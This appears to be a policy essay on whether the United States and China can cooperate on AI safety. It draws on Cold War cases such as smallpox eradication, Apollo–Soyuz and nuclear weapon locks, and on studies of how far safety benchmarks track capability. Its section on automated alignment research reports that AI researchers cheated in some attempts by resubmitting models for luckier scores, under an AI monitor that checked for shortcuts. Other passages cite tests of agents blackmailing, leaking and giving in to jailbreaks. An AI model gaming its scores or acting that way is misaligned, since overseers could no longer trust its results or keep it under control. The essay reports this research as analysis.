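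In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, and three died, according to CNS's *Jonathan Tucker*. The first was a young woman who had been working on a research ship. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, believes the ship sailed too close to an island where the Soviet military was testing the virus, and the wind carried particles across the deck. Atlas and Clover thought the source still needed investigation. Wherever the virus came from, Moscow hid the outbreak from WHO while helping to lead a campaign that relied on countries to report their cases.

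The campaign may also have made the weapon more useful. Countries stopped routine vaccination once smallpox had gone, so most people alive today have no protection against it, as *Progression of Pathogenic Events in Cynomolgus Macaques Infected with Variola Virus* points out. Far fewer people would have been immune to an attack in 1990 than in 1970. Soviet citizens were losing their immunity too, which made the weapon more dangerous to the Soviet Union itself. The work on field specimens also gave a Soviet laboratory a legitimate supply of the virus from abroad, which a weapons programme could have exploited.

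In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev recalled that Moscow and Atlanta collaborated amid strong mutual suspicion about weapons research. He thought smallpox was a very low weapons threat for many technical reasons, but he was not a neutral judge, because he directed Vector, a Siberian laboratory in the Soviet weapons programme. Vector and the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta now hold the world's two official stocks of the virus.

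American policy may have encouraged the Soviet biological weapons programme. In the late 1960s, while one part of the American government was fighting smallpox alongside Soviet doctors, another ran a deception campaign to suggest, falsely, that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never given up such weapons, a fear that lay behind the Soviet programme.

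Rivals can evidently cooperate against a pathogen while racing to exploit it. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to eradicate natural smallpox, but the Soviet Union also saw the virus as a military asset, and years of joint work neither exposed its weapon nor stopped it. The campaign was still clearly worthwhile. It ended a disease that had been killing well over a million people a year, and the Soviet Union never launched the attack it had prepared for. If it had, the end of vaccination would have weighed heavily against the campaign's benefits.

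### Apollo–Soyuz

On 24 May 1972, during a summit in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement on cooperation in space that provided for a joint flight in 1975. The practical purpose was to make rescue possible, since American and Soviet spacecraft couldn't dock with each other and neither country could reach a crew stranded in the other's ship. Both governments also wanted a public symbol of détente, and the flight would let the Soviet Union appear as an equal partner after losing the race to the Moon.

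The existing docking systems had a probe on one ship and a matching socket on the other, so two ships with probes couldn't connect. Soviet and American engineers designed a ring that could join with another of the same kind. Either ship could extend its ring, and guides around the edge slid between the other ship's guides to line the two up. Latches then caught, and the ship that had extended its ring drew it back in to pull the hulls together and make an airtight seal.

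The engineers had to agree only on the parts of the docking units that touched. Each country built its own unit, with different machinery behind the rings. The Americans used hydraulics to absorb the shock of contact, and the Soviets used an electromechanical system. This limited the technical information they had to exchange, and neither side had to hand over its designs for the rest of the spacecraft.

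The two ships also had different atmospheres. Apollo used almost pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure, while Soyuz used ordinary air at normal pressure, so moving straight from Soyuz to Apollo could have given someone the bends. The Americans built an airlock to connect the ships, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to shorten the time crews had to spend in the airlock.

Soyuz took off on 15 July 1975 and Apollo followed seven and a half hours later. They docked on 17 July, and their commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, shook hands through the open hatch. The ships stayed together for about two days.

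Secrecy was harder to manage than the engineering. The Soviet space programme had grown out of the missile programme, and Moscow normally concealed its failures. American critics of the joint flight complained that the Soviets would gain American technology without giving anything in return. NASA was more worried about safety, since three cosmonauts had died in 1971 when their Soyuz lost its air. Soviet engineers explained that accident to the Americans, and when another Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, Moscow told NASA within days. But when the Soviets flew a full rehearsal in December 1974, they told NASA only after launch.

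Each side disclosed what the other needed to know to keep its crew alive and tried to withhold the rest. A similar rule might work for AI incidents if the facts a rival needs to protect itself are separate from those that would help it compete.

Plans to follow the flight with larger joint projects did not survive the end of détente. The two governments renewed the space agreement in 1977 and discussed docking an American shuttle with a Soviet space station, but the talks produced no mission. President Reagan let the agreement lapse in 1982 as part of his response to martial law in Poland. Some less prominent work continued. American scientists kept placing experiments aboard Soviet biology satellites. In June 1982, weeks after the agreement lapsed, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite of a system for locating distress beacons from ships and aircraft, which it was building with the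 United States, Canada and France. A new space agreement followed in 1987, and a later version of the docking ring joined American shuttles to the Russian station Mir in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Apollo-Soyuz mission depended on the détente it was meant to celebrate, but the Cospas-Sarsat search-and-rescue satellites saved lives regardless of relations between the superpowers. Cancelling the satellite system would have hurt every country's sailors and pilots.

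### A joint research institute

The two blocs also founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, in 1972. Its scientists studied problems that many countries shared, such as energy and the environment. Anthony De Luca-Baratta's opinion piece in The National Interest, *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, proposes IIASA as the model for an AI safety institute that Washington and Beijing would fund together. Some officials had worried that IIASA would be used for espionage, but he writes that this never became a major problem because IIASA did no secret research.

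That rule protected secrets by keeping them out of the institute. An AI institute run the same way could study published methods, but its staff couldn't examine the training or internal workings of unreleased frontier models, where some of the most useful safety information is likely to be. As détente ended, the Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in the Cold War institute in the early 1980s, and a private American academy took over the membership. The institute is still at work, but it did not noticeably soften the rivalry.

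### What AI has in common with these cases

Apollo–Soyuz offers the most practical lesson for AI. Two governments can agree on a format for incident reports, for instance, without showing each other their models, much as American and Soviet engineers agreed on the docking ring. The early nuclear locks could likewise be explained to a rival without revealing the design of the weapons.

Cooperation on AI safety will be harder to keep out of leaders' view than the smallpox campaign, in which health officials could settle disputes quietly because presidents weren't paying attention. Trump and Xi discuss AI in person, and ministers describe it as a race that their country must win. In this respect the new dialogue looks more like Apollo–Soyuz, which leaders launched at a summit and which lost its political support when relations soured. The dialogue also has no equivalent of WHO to run the work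 and take the credit.

The biggest difference is that smallpox threatened both superpowers from outside their rivalry, while the dangers of AI come from the systems that the rivals are competing to build. Neither superpower had to give up a weapon or slow its economy to fight smallpox, and giving vaccine to India did not reduce Soviet military power. To reduce the dangers of AI, each government has to restrict or change its own country's AI systems, and the rival may learn something useful from how it does so. Even terrorist misuse, which most resembles smallpox because a third party threatens both countries, would probably depend on models made by American or Chinese companies.

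The two countries also cannot eliminate the problem permanently, since every more capable model may bring new risks. The closest parallel to AI in these cases is therefore the smallpox virus in a Soviet weapons laboratory. It endangered everyone, but the Soviet Union wanted to have it, and cooperation did not extend to that laboratory.

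## Whether safety research can be separated from capability gains

American and Soviet engineers could share a docking ring because it revealed little about how either country built the rest of its spacecraft. AI safety research can seldom be separated so cleanly from work on capabilities. Developers make a model safer by changing how they train, test or inspect it, and they make it more capable in the same ways.

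### Four ways safety work raises capability

Elmgren describes these side effects in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Some techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, directly improve both safety and capabilities. People judge a model's answers, and depending on which answers they reward, the model can become more likely to refuse to help build a bomb or better at writing code. Elmgren points out that the same procedure could teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

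A rival can also repurpose a safety test. Suppose American officials write a hundred hacking tasks, and a program that checks whether each attempt worked, to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack. A rival developer could run its own model on the tasks thousands of times and reward every success, which would train the model to hack better. Tests that measure a dangerous skill more accurately are also more useful for teaching it.

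Safety research may also produce insights that others use to build better systems. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, is mainly meant to give developers evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Elmgren writes that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired more efficient architectures, the basic designs of AI systems. The new designs made AI cheaper to build but no safer, which is especially helpful to Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips. This side effect is hard to manage because researchers can't tell in advance which findings will have it.

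Finally, a safer model can be used in more places. A general who won't let an error-prone model sort drone footage may accept one that makes a tenth of the mistakes. Elmgren warns that China would become a stronger competitor, that its forces might adopt systems that are safer than before but still unreliable enough to start a crisis, and that the effects of a large accident could spread beyond its borders. American officials worried about similar risk compensation if they gave nuclear locks to Pakistan, which might then have felt able to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

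A government can avoid some of these effects by choosing what to share, such as by keeping its hacking tasks to itself. But it can't avoid the effect on deployment, because any technique that makes AI more reliable also makes people more willing to use it.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first broad attempt to measure how far AI safety tests overlap with general capability. Researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. They proceeded as follows:

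1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale, which gave a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
3. They found the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, $PC_1$. The capability score of model $i$ is then $(B\cdot PC_1)_i$.
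4. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relation, and minus 100 per cent means the reverse order.

The single capability score was a reasonable summary because it captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, compared with about 82 per cent between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Ren and colleagues counted correlations under 40 per cent as low. In the table below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

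| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI that outperforms people) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
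| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating a user's opinion back to them | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on those benchmarks and announce an advance in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

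Before sharing safety research, a government would ask whether it makes models more capable. These correlations are only partial evidence, because they show that more capable models tend to score higher on some safety tests, not that safety work increases capability. A model may do well on ETHICS simply because it understands text well, and training it on moral examples wouldn't necessarily improve its mathematics. The correlations are more useful for judging claims about a technique. If the only evidence for a safety technique is a higher score on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, it may be a capability technique, and a government should want to see that it works with capability held fixed.

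A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark safe to share either. The weapons benchmark has the most negative correlation in the table because it is a capability test with the scoring reversed, so a model that knows less scores higher. Ren and colleagues rightly conclude that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, but a rival that wanted a model with weapons knowledge could still train it to get the answers right.

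Sometimes a better measure can separate safety from capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. Let $c$ be the confidence a model states and $p_c$ the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. The score then splits into two parts:

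$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but assigns 99 per cent confidence is overconfident, yet it has a better Brier score, about 0.10, because greater accuracy shrinks the score's refinement term. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 per cent for a measure based on calibration error alone. Two rivals comparing their work on calibration could agree to use the calibration-only measure.

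### Later studies

The models in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old. In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of them for most of their analysis. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability benchmarks was strongly negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

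The result for bias seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found low correlations between bias benchmarks and capability. The difference depends partly on how one scores the BBQ benchmark. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had separated the ambiguous questions, where the correlation with capability was low, from those with a clear answer, where it was 76.8 per cent. Desai and colleagues add that recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

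Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer who gets a model to refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones has probably done more than make it more capable. Test format also affected the results. Scores on benchmarks judged by an AI model resembled each other more than scores on benchmarks about the same subject did. Some of the overlap between safety and capability may therefore come from how researchers ask and mark the questions.

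Results are less stable for agents, AI systems that act through software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. General-knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, though the latter weakened to −0.16 with more models. Two of the safety scores seemed to trade off against each other in an early sample of seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but in a sample of 18 the correlation was 0.02. Studies this small can't settle how closely safety and capability are related.

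Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who developed them. This suggests that a developer's choices can affect safety separately from capability, though the companies differ in many other ways. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's rating for general quality and its score for safe behaviour. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general growth in capability would predict.

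The studies suggest that more capable models usually score higher on tests of what a model knows or can work out. This is often not true for tests of how a model chooses to behave, and more capable models sometimes do worse on them. Training that changes a model's behaviour should therefore be easier to separate from capability gains than training that helps it reason. Ren and colleagues suggested a similar distinction for ethics benchmarks but warned against relying on it without measurement. None of these correlation studies ran the direct test, which would be to apply a safety technique and measure how much more capable the model became.

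### Four risks in four areas

Two governments might share more than benchmarks and training techniques. Bucknall and colleagues assess four risks in each of four areas of technical cooperation.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems and computing | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely if both sides already know the kind of fact to be checked | Possible, for example chip designs or data-centre security | Hidden flaws that let a rival fake compliance |
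| Protocols: agreed procedures and good practice | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the subject | No access to AI systems, but states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Possible | Possible, though shared use is easier to watch | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations: tests of what AI systems can do | Mostly indirect | Possible through methods for drawing out a model's best performance | Likely in tests of weapons or hacking skills | Small for shared questions, larger for joint testing |

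Verification appears to be one of the easier areas for cooperation because it usually confirms something that one side has already claimed. For example, checking a developer's claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset is less intrusive than finding out from scratch what the training data were. A method for proving how much computing a training run used is also unlikely to help anyone train a better model. Verification still carries some risk. Some mathematical methods could reveal properties of a system that its own developers hadn't noticed, and a partner might build a secret flaw into a jointly designed device. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

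Protocols are easier still, because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two governments could agree, for example, on how well a developer should protect its model from theft, while keeping their own security arrangements secret. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies and officials pushed telecommunications standards that favoured China and that Chinese authorities could then require foreign firms to follow. They consider such misuse an exception.

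Infrastructure is harder to separate from capability gains because the same computers can train a safer model or a more dangerous one. But sharing them lets each side watch what the other runs. Some research software carries little risk, such as Inspect, a set of testing tools released by the British government's AI Safety Institute. A jointly owned computing centre would be much harder to police.

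Evaluations are often hard to separate from capability gains because testers need ways to get a model to do its best. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A tester who shares such a technique is sharing a way to make models more capable. But two countries could exchange tests for false or biased answers without giving away much, and they could study what makes a test reliable without using any secret system.

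Projects within each area therefore differ widely, and a government would need to judge each one separately. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out infrastructure or evaluations. They also assess only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits for later work. That matters, since the easiest areas are easy largely because they teach a rival little. Writing down existing good practice may spread it to more developers, but it won't show anyone a new way to control a model. Verification helps most when there is a promise to verify, and narrow cooperation contains few such promises. Alignment research, which could do more to make a rival's AI safe, isn't one of the four areas.

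### Keeping to non-technical subjects

Elmgren is more cautious, suggesting that it may be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The two sides could compare their frameworks for managing AI risk, discuss which abilities should count as red lines, or exchange lessons about running a safety institute. The United States might also learn from China's experience with incident reporting. When Elmgren wrote in January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while Americans were still discussing how such a scheme should work.

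One objection to withholding safety research is that China's researchers could discover most of the techniques themselves. Elmgren accepts that secrecy may only delay them, but argues that a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. By Bessent's estimate, a few months would be most of the American lead. This is a good reason to be careful with safety work that clearly improves capabilities, but not to withhold work that has almost no effect on them.

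Elmgren agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols and disagrees with them mainly about verification. Tools that measure how much computing a data centre uses are clearly technical, yet they probably reveal less about AI than a frank discussion of how each side tests its models. A rule against technical subjects would exclude the tools but might allow the discussion.

Red lines are another case where the rule would be hard to keep. Two governments can declare that no model should be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, but to apply the declaration they have to decide how to test for that ability, which requires technical evaluations. If they don't share tests, each has to trust the other's claim that its models are below the line.

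The rule has the advantage of being simple enough for officials who aren't AI specialists to follow. But it would change less than it seems to, because researchers already exchange much technical work in public. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it has kept that position. A ban on technical talks between governments would mainly affect unpublished work and the know-how people pick up by working together, not those papers.

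### Automated alignment research

Recent work on automating safety research makes the problem harder. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, to look for ways of fixing ten faults in other models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, the system worked like this:

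1. AI agents surveyed the existing research on the fault.
2. Five AI researchers worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it, and an AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.
3. The method trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
4. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five could see it. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

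On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

A method that raised a model's score from 40 to 70 per cent closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across several benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve the model's score on just one of them scored zero.

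The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the AI system beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the humans each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 methods.

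This is only limited evidence that safety research can be separated from capability gains. The system rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so the training made models safer without making them much worse. But a government considering whether to share a method would want to know whether it made models better. The check covered only three kinds of ability and was designed to catch losses, so a method that raised capability would have passed.

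The bigger difficulty is that the system's basic cycle of proposing a training method, trying it, scoring it and trying again doesn't require the score to measure safety. If a developer replaced the safety benchmarks with coding problems, the same system could search for ways to make a model better at programming. Chen and colleagues reported only safety experiments, so how well this would work is an open question. But they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, the system might do better at capability research than at safety research.

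One can still share the products of such a system without sharing the system. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The winning solution used about 2,400 examples. A rival that received those examples would learn much less about automating research than one that received the system. (The early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten faults.)

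Governments can no longer choose whether to share this system, because Chen and colleagues have published their code. To use it, a developer also needs a model good enough to do the research, which the code doesn't include. Governments will face the same choice again with more powerful systems that companies keep private.

Automated research could also spread mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research may produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The danger is greatest in tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing faults with clear tests, but they still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it involved automated researchers resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. If two rivals relied on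 the same flawed system, both might trust unsafe models. Separate research would give each a better chance of catching the other's mistakes.

### How well different kinds of work separate

Agreed definitions of an incident, formats for reporting one and general procedures for managing risk can largely be separated from capability gains, because none of them requires anyone to explain how a model works. Most methods for confirming how much computing a developer has used can be separated too, provided that both sides can inspect the tools for hidden flaws. The same is true of tests for false or biased answers and research on what makes a test reliable. All of this work could make a government more willing to rely on AI, but it gives a rival very little help in building it.

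Training that changes a model's behaviour can be partly separated from capability gains. Examples include training a model to resist jailbreaks, to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, or to stop flattering its users. There is fairly good evidence that behaviour can improve separately from capability, though most of it comes from comparing models. However, people will want to use the better-behaved models for more things. Interpretability research is also partly separable. Most of its findings may not help anyone build a stronger system, but an occasional one will, and by then it may be too late to take it back.

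General methods for training on human preferences are hard to separate from capability gains, as are tests that teach hacking or weapons skills and techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Research on supervising AI that outperforms people is also hard to separate, at least on the benchmarks researchers have used, which measure little besides capability. A shared computing centre or a general system for automating alignment research would be the hardest to separate, because a rival could use it for capability research with little change. Whether a leading country should share such work anyway depends on how much it fears a rival's unsafe AI compared with a rival's stronger AI.

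## How the United States shared nuclear safety technology

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how to lock its nuclear warheads. Thirty years later it withheld similar help from China, even though it was on much better terms with China than it had been with the Soviet Union under Khrushchev. This suggests that a shared fear of accidents is not enough to make rivals cooperate.

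### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link is a coded switch in the circuit that arms a nuclear weapon. Until someone enters the right code, the arming signal can't get through, so neither a thief nor a rogue commander can set the weapon off. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. The earliest ones were little more than combination locks. Later versions encrypt some of the settings a weapon needs to detonate properly, and some will wreck the weapon without a nuclear explosion if anyone tries to bypass them.

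An environmental sensing device protects mainly against accidents. It blocks the arming circuit until it has measured the conditions of a real flight. For a missile warhead, these might be sustained acceleration from the rocket motor, then sharp deceleration as the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. A warhead that falls off a truck doesn't go through that sequence, so it stays unarmed.

An engineer who hears that the Americans have put a combination lock in a weapon's arming circuit can design one himself. But a sensor or an advanced lock has to fit a particular weapon, so a foreign expert would need to know how the missile flies and which parts a thief would attack first to give useful advice. To answer questions, he might also have to draw on the secret design of his own country's weapons.

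### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that this difference largely explains whom the United States helped. He used interviews and archives to compare four cases.

| Case | Technology | Contact between weapons engineers | Political relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Little | Hostile, with crises over Berlin and Cuba | Shared |
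| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Some, under tight control | Trade and talks, but fear of spying | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Sanctions, then an alliance against terrorism | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Fairly friendly at first | Shared |

A government can share a simple device by explaining the idea behind it. Complex devices also require tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Engineers pass it on by talking and working together, and either side may reveal a secret in the process. Ding argues that engineers who meet regularly learn to trust each other and to help without giving away sensitive information. Without that history, a government has good reason to refuse to help, even when it wants its rival's weapons to be safer.

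American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, after the Soviet collapse left Russia struggling to pay and protect its nuclear establishment. A formal exchange on warhead safety and security followed in 1994. The scientists agreed on security rules in advance and discussed procedures and general techniques instead of specific designs. It also helped that they met as equals. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so each side knew things the other found useful.

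In a RAND commentary, Elmgren draws a similar lesson but also applies it to the Soviet case, crediting earlier contact for that cooperation's success. Contact matters less to Ding's argument about the Soviet case, because a basic lock takes little explaining.

### Pakistan and the cost of sharing

The more usual explanations are that a president who helps a rival with its nuclear weapons may suffer politically at home, and that the help may encourage more countries to build them. Both worries were strong with Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty forbids its nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and it doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. Giving Pakistan American locks could also have looked like a reward for testing.

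American officials also feared risk compensation: once Pakistan had locks, it might keep its weapons at higher readiness. Analysts generally believed that Pakistan stored its warheads in parts, away from its missiles. This was a crude safeguard against unauthorised use, since a rogue officer would have had to collect and assemble the parts. With good locks, Pakistan's generals might decide that they no longer needed to store the weapons this way.

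Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pakistan keeps its weapons ready to fire 5 per cent of the time, and that a lock removes four-fifths of the risk that someone uses a ready weapon without permission. If Pakistan then keeps the weapons ready half the time, they are exposed for ten times as long at a fifth of the risk, so the total risk of unauthorized use doubles. The risk that leaders order a launch by mistake, for example after a false warning, would rise tenfold, because a lock doesn't protect against it.

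However, this argument holds only if the lack of locks kept the weapons in storage. If Pakistan was going to raise their readiness anyway, so that it could respond quickly to India, then withholding the locks only left them without a safeguard. American officials couldn't know which was true. That uncertainty makes risk compensation easy to invoke, and it would count against almost any safety device if nobody had to estimate the size of the effect.

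Pakistani officials feared that American locks, which stop a weapon from firing without a code, would also contain a hidden switch that let the United States disable the weapon. The United States instead spent roughly $100 million after 2001 on other help, such as training, helicopters and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

The fear of backdoors supports Ding's distinction. A country that receives finished hardware has to trust the supplier with its deterrent, while one that receives only the idea of a lock builds the lock itself and has nothing foreign to inspect. The recipient of a complex device therefore needs trust at least as much as the donor does.

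### The laboratory exchange with China

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. In his first-hand account, politics played a much larger part in the Chinese case (Hecker 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*).

China had asked for permissive action links well before the period Ding studied. In the early 1980s, Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and he brought back a request for help with the locks. The Department of Energy turned it down, citing the NPT, which Agnew thought was very short-sighted. The legal objection looks weaker than in Pakistan's case, because the treaty counts China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, among the nuclear powers.

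By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China's warheads relied more on careful handling than on safe design. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. The Americans also thought Russia might by then have helped China with locks. If so, the refusal had not kept the technology out of China, and Washington had lost a chance to influence Chinese practice.

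In October 1994, Hecker led a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. The Chinese scientists were candid and particularly interested in making their weapons safer. They were also still competing on capabilities, and that same week, without telling their guests, they conducted a nuclear test that helped them develop more advanced warheads.

Hecker wanted the two sides to start with basic science because he thought this was the best way to build the trust they would need to work on weapons safety. He was trying to put into practice an idea very close to Ding's theory. But the State Department restricted the exchange to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material. A group of officials from six agencies oversaw it, and much of Washington worried about spying and about China's possible links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North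 Korea. Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

The remaining exchange was useful. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting and tracking nuclear material, but the two sides never progressed to working on locks for warheads.

Ding is probably right that the engineers lacked the trust to go further, but they lacked it partly because officials had kept them apart. His explanation and the political one therefore overlap. Chinese scientists had been visiting American national laboratories since 1972, and by 1994 weapons scientists in both countries were eager to do more. A government that fears the political consequences of cooperation can limit contact, then cite the lack of trust as a reason to withhold help.

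### The Cox Report

A spying scandal ended the exchange in 1999. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In 1998 a House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and it soon widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons.

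The New York Times reported the allegations on its front page in March 1999, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence that April. It found that China had indeed obtained classified weapons information by spying, which had probably speeded up its programme, but that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also wanted the government to assess separately what contact between the laboratories was worth, including its possible benefits for safety. Hecker complains that Washington ignored this advice. He isn't neutral, since he had run the laboratory at the centre of the scandal,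 but the dates support him on one point. The informant came forward before the first workshop, so the workshops can't have been the source of that leak. (Earlier visits could have been.)

China broke off all contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, he learned that the general in charge of China's warhead programme wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The responsible American official could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Chinese weapons scientists were also aggrieved because many of their countrymen believed the report and decided that the heroes of the bomb programme were thieves. Neither Bush's administration nor Obama's ever sent the letter.

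Cooperation survived in areas further from weapons. The American laboratories worked with China's civilian nuclear institute and helped secure radioactive material at 11 facilities near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on dangers such as nuclear terrorism. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. NTI still held an unofficial meeting of experts from both countries near Beijing in July 2026.

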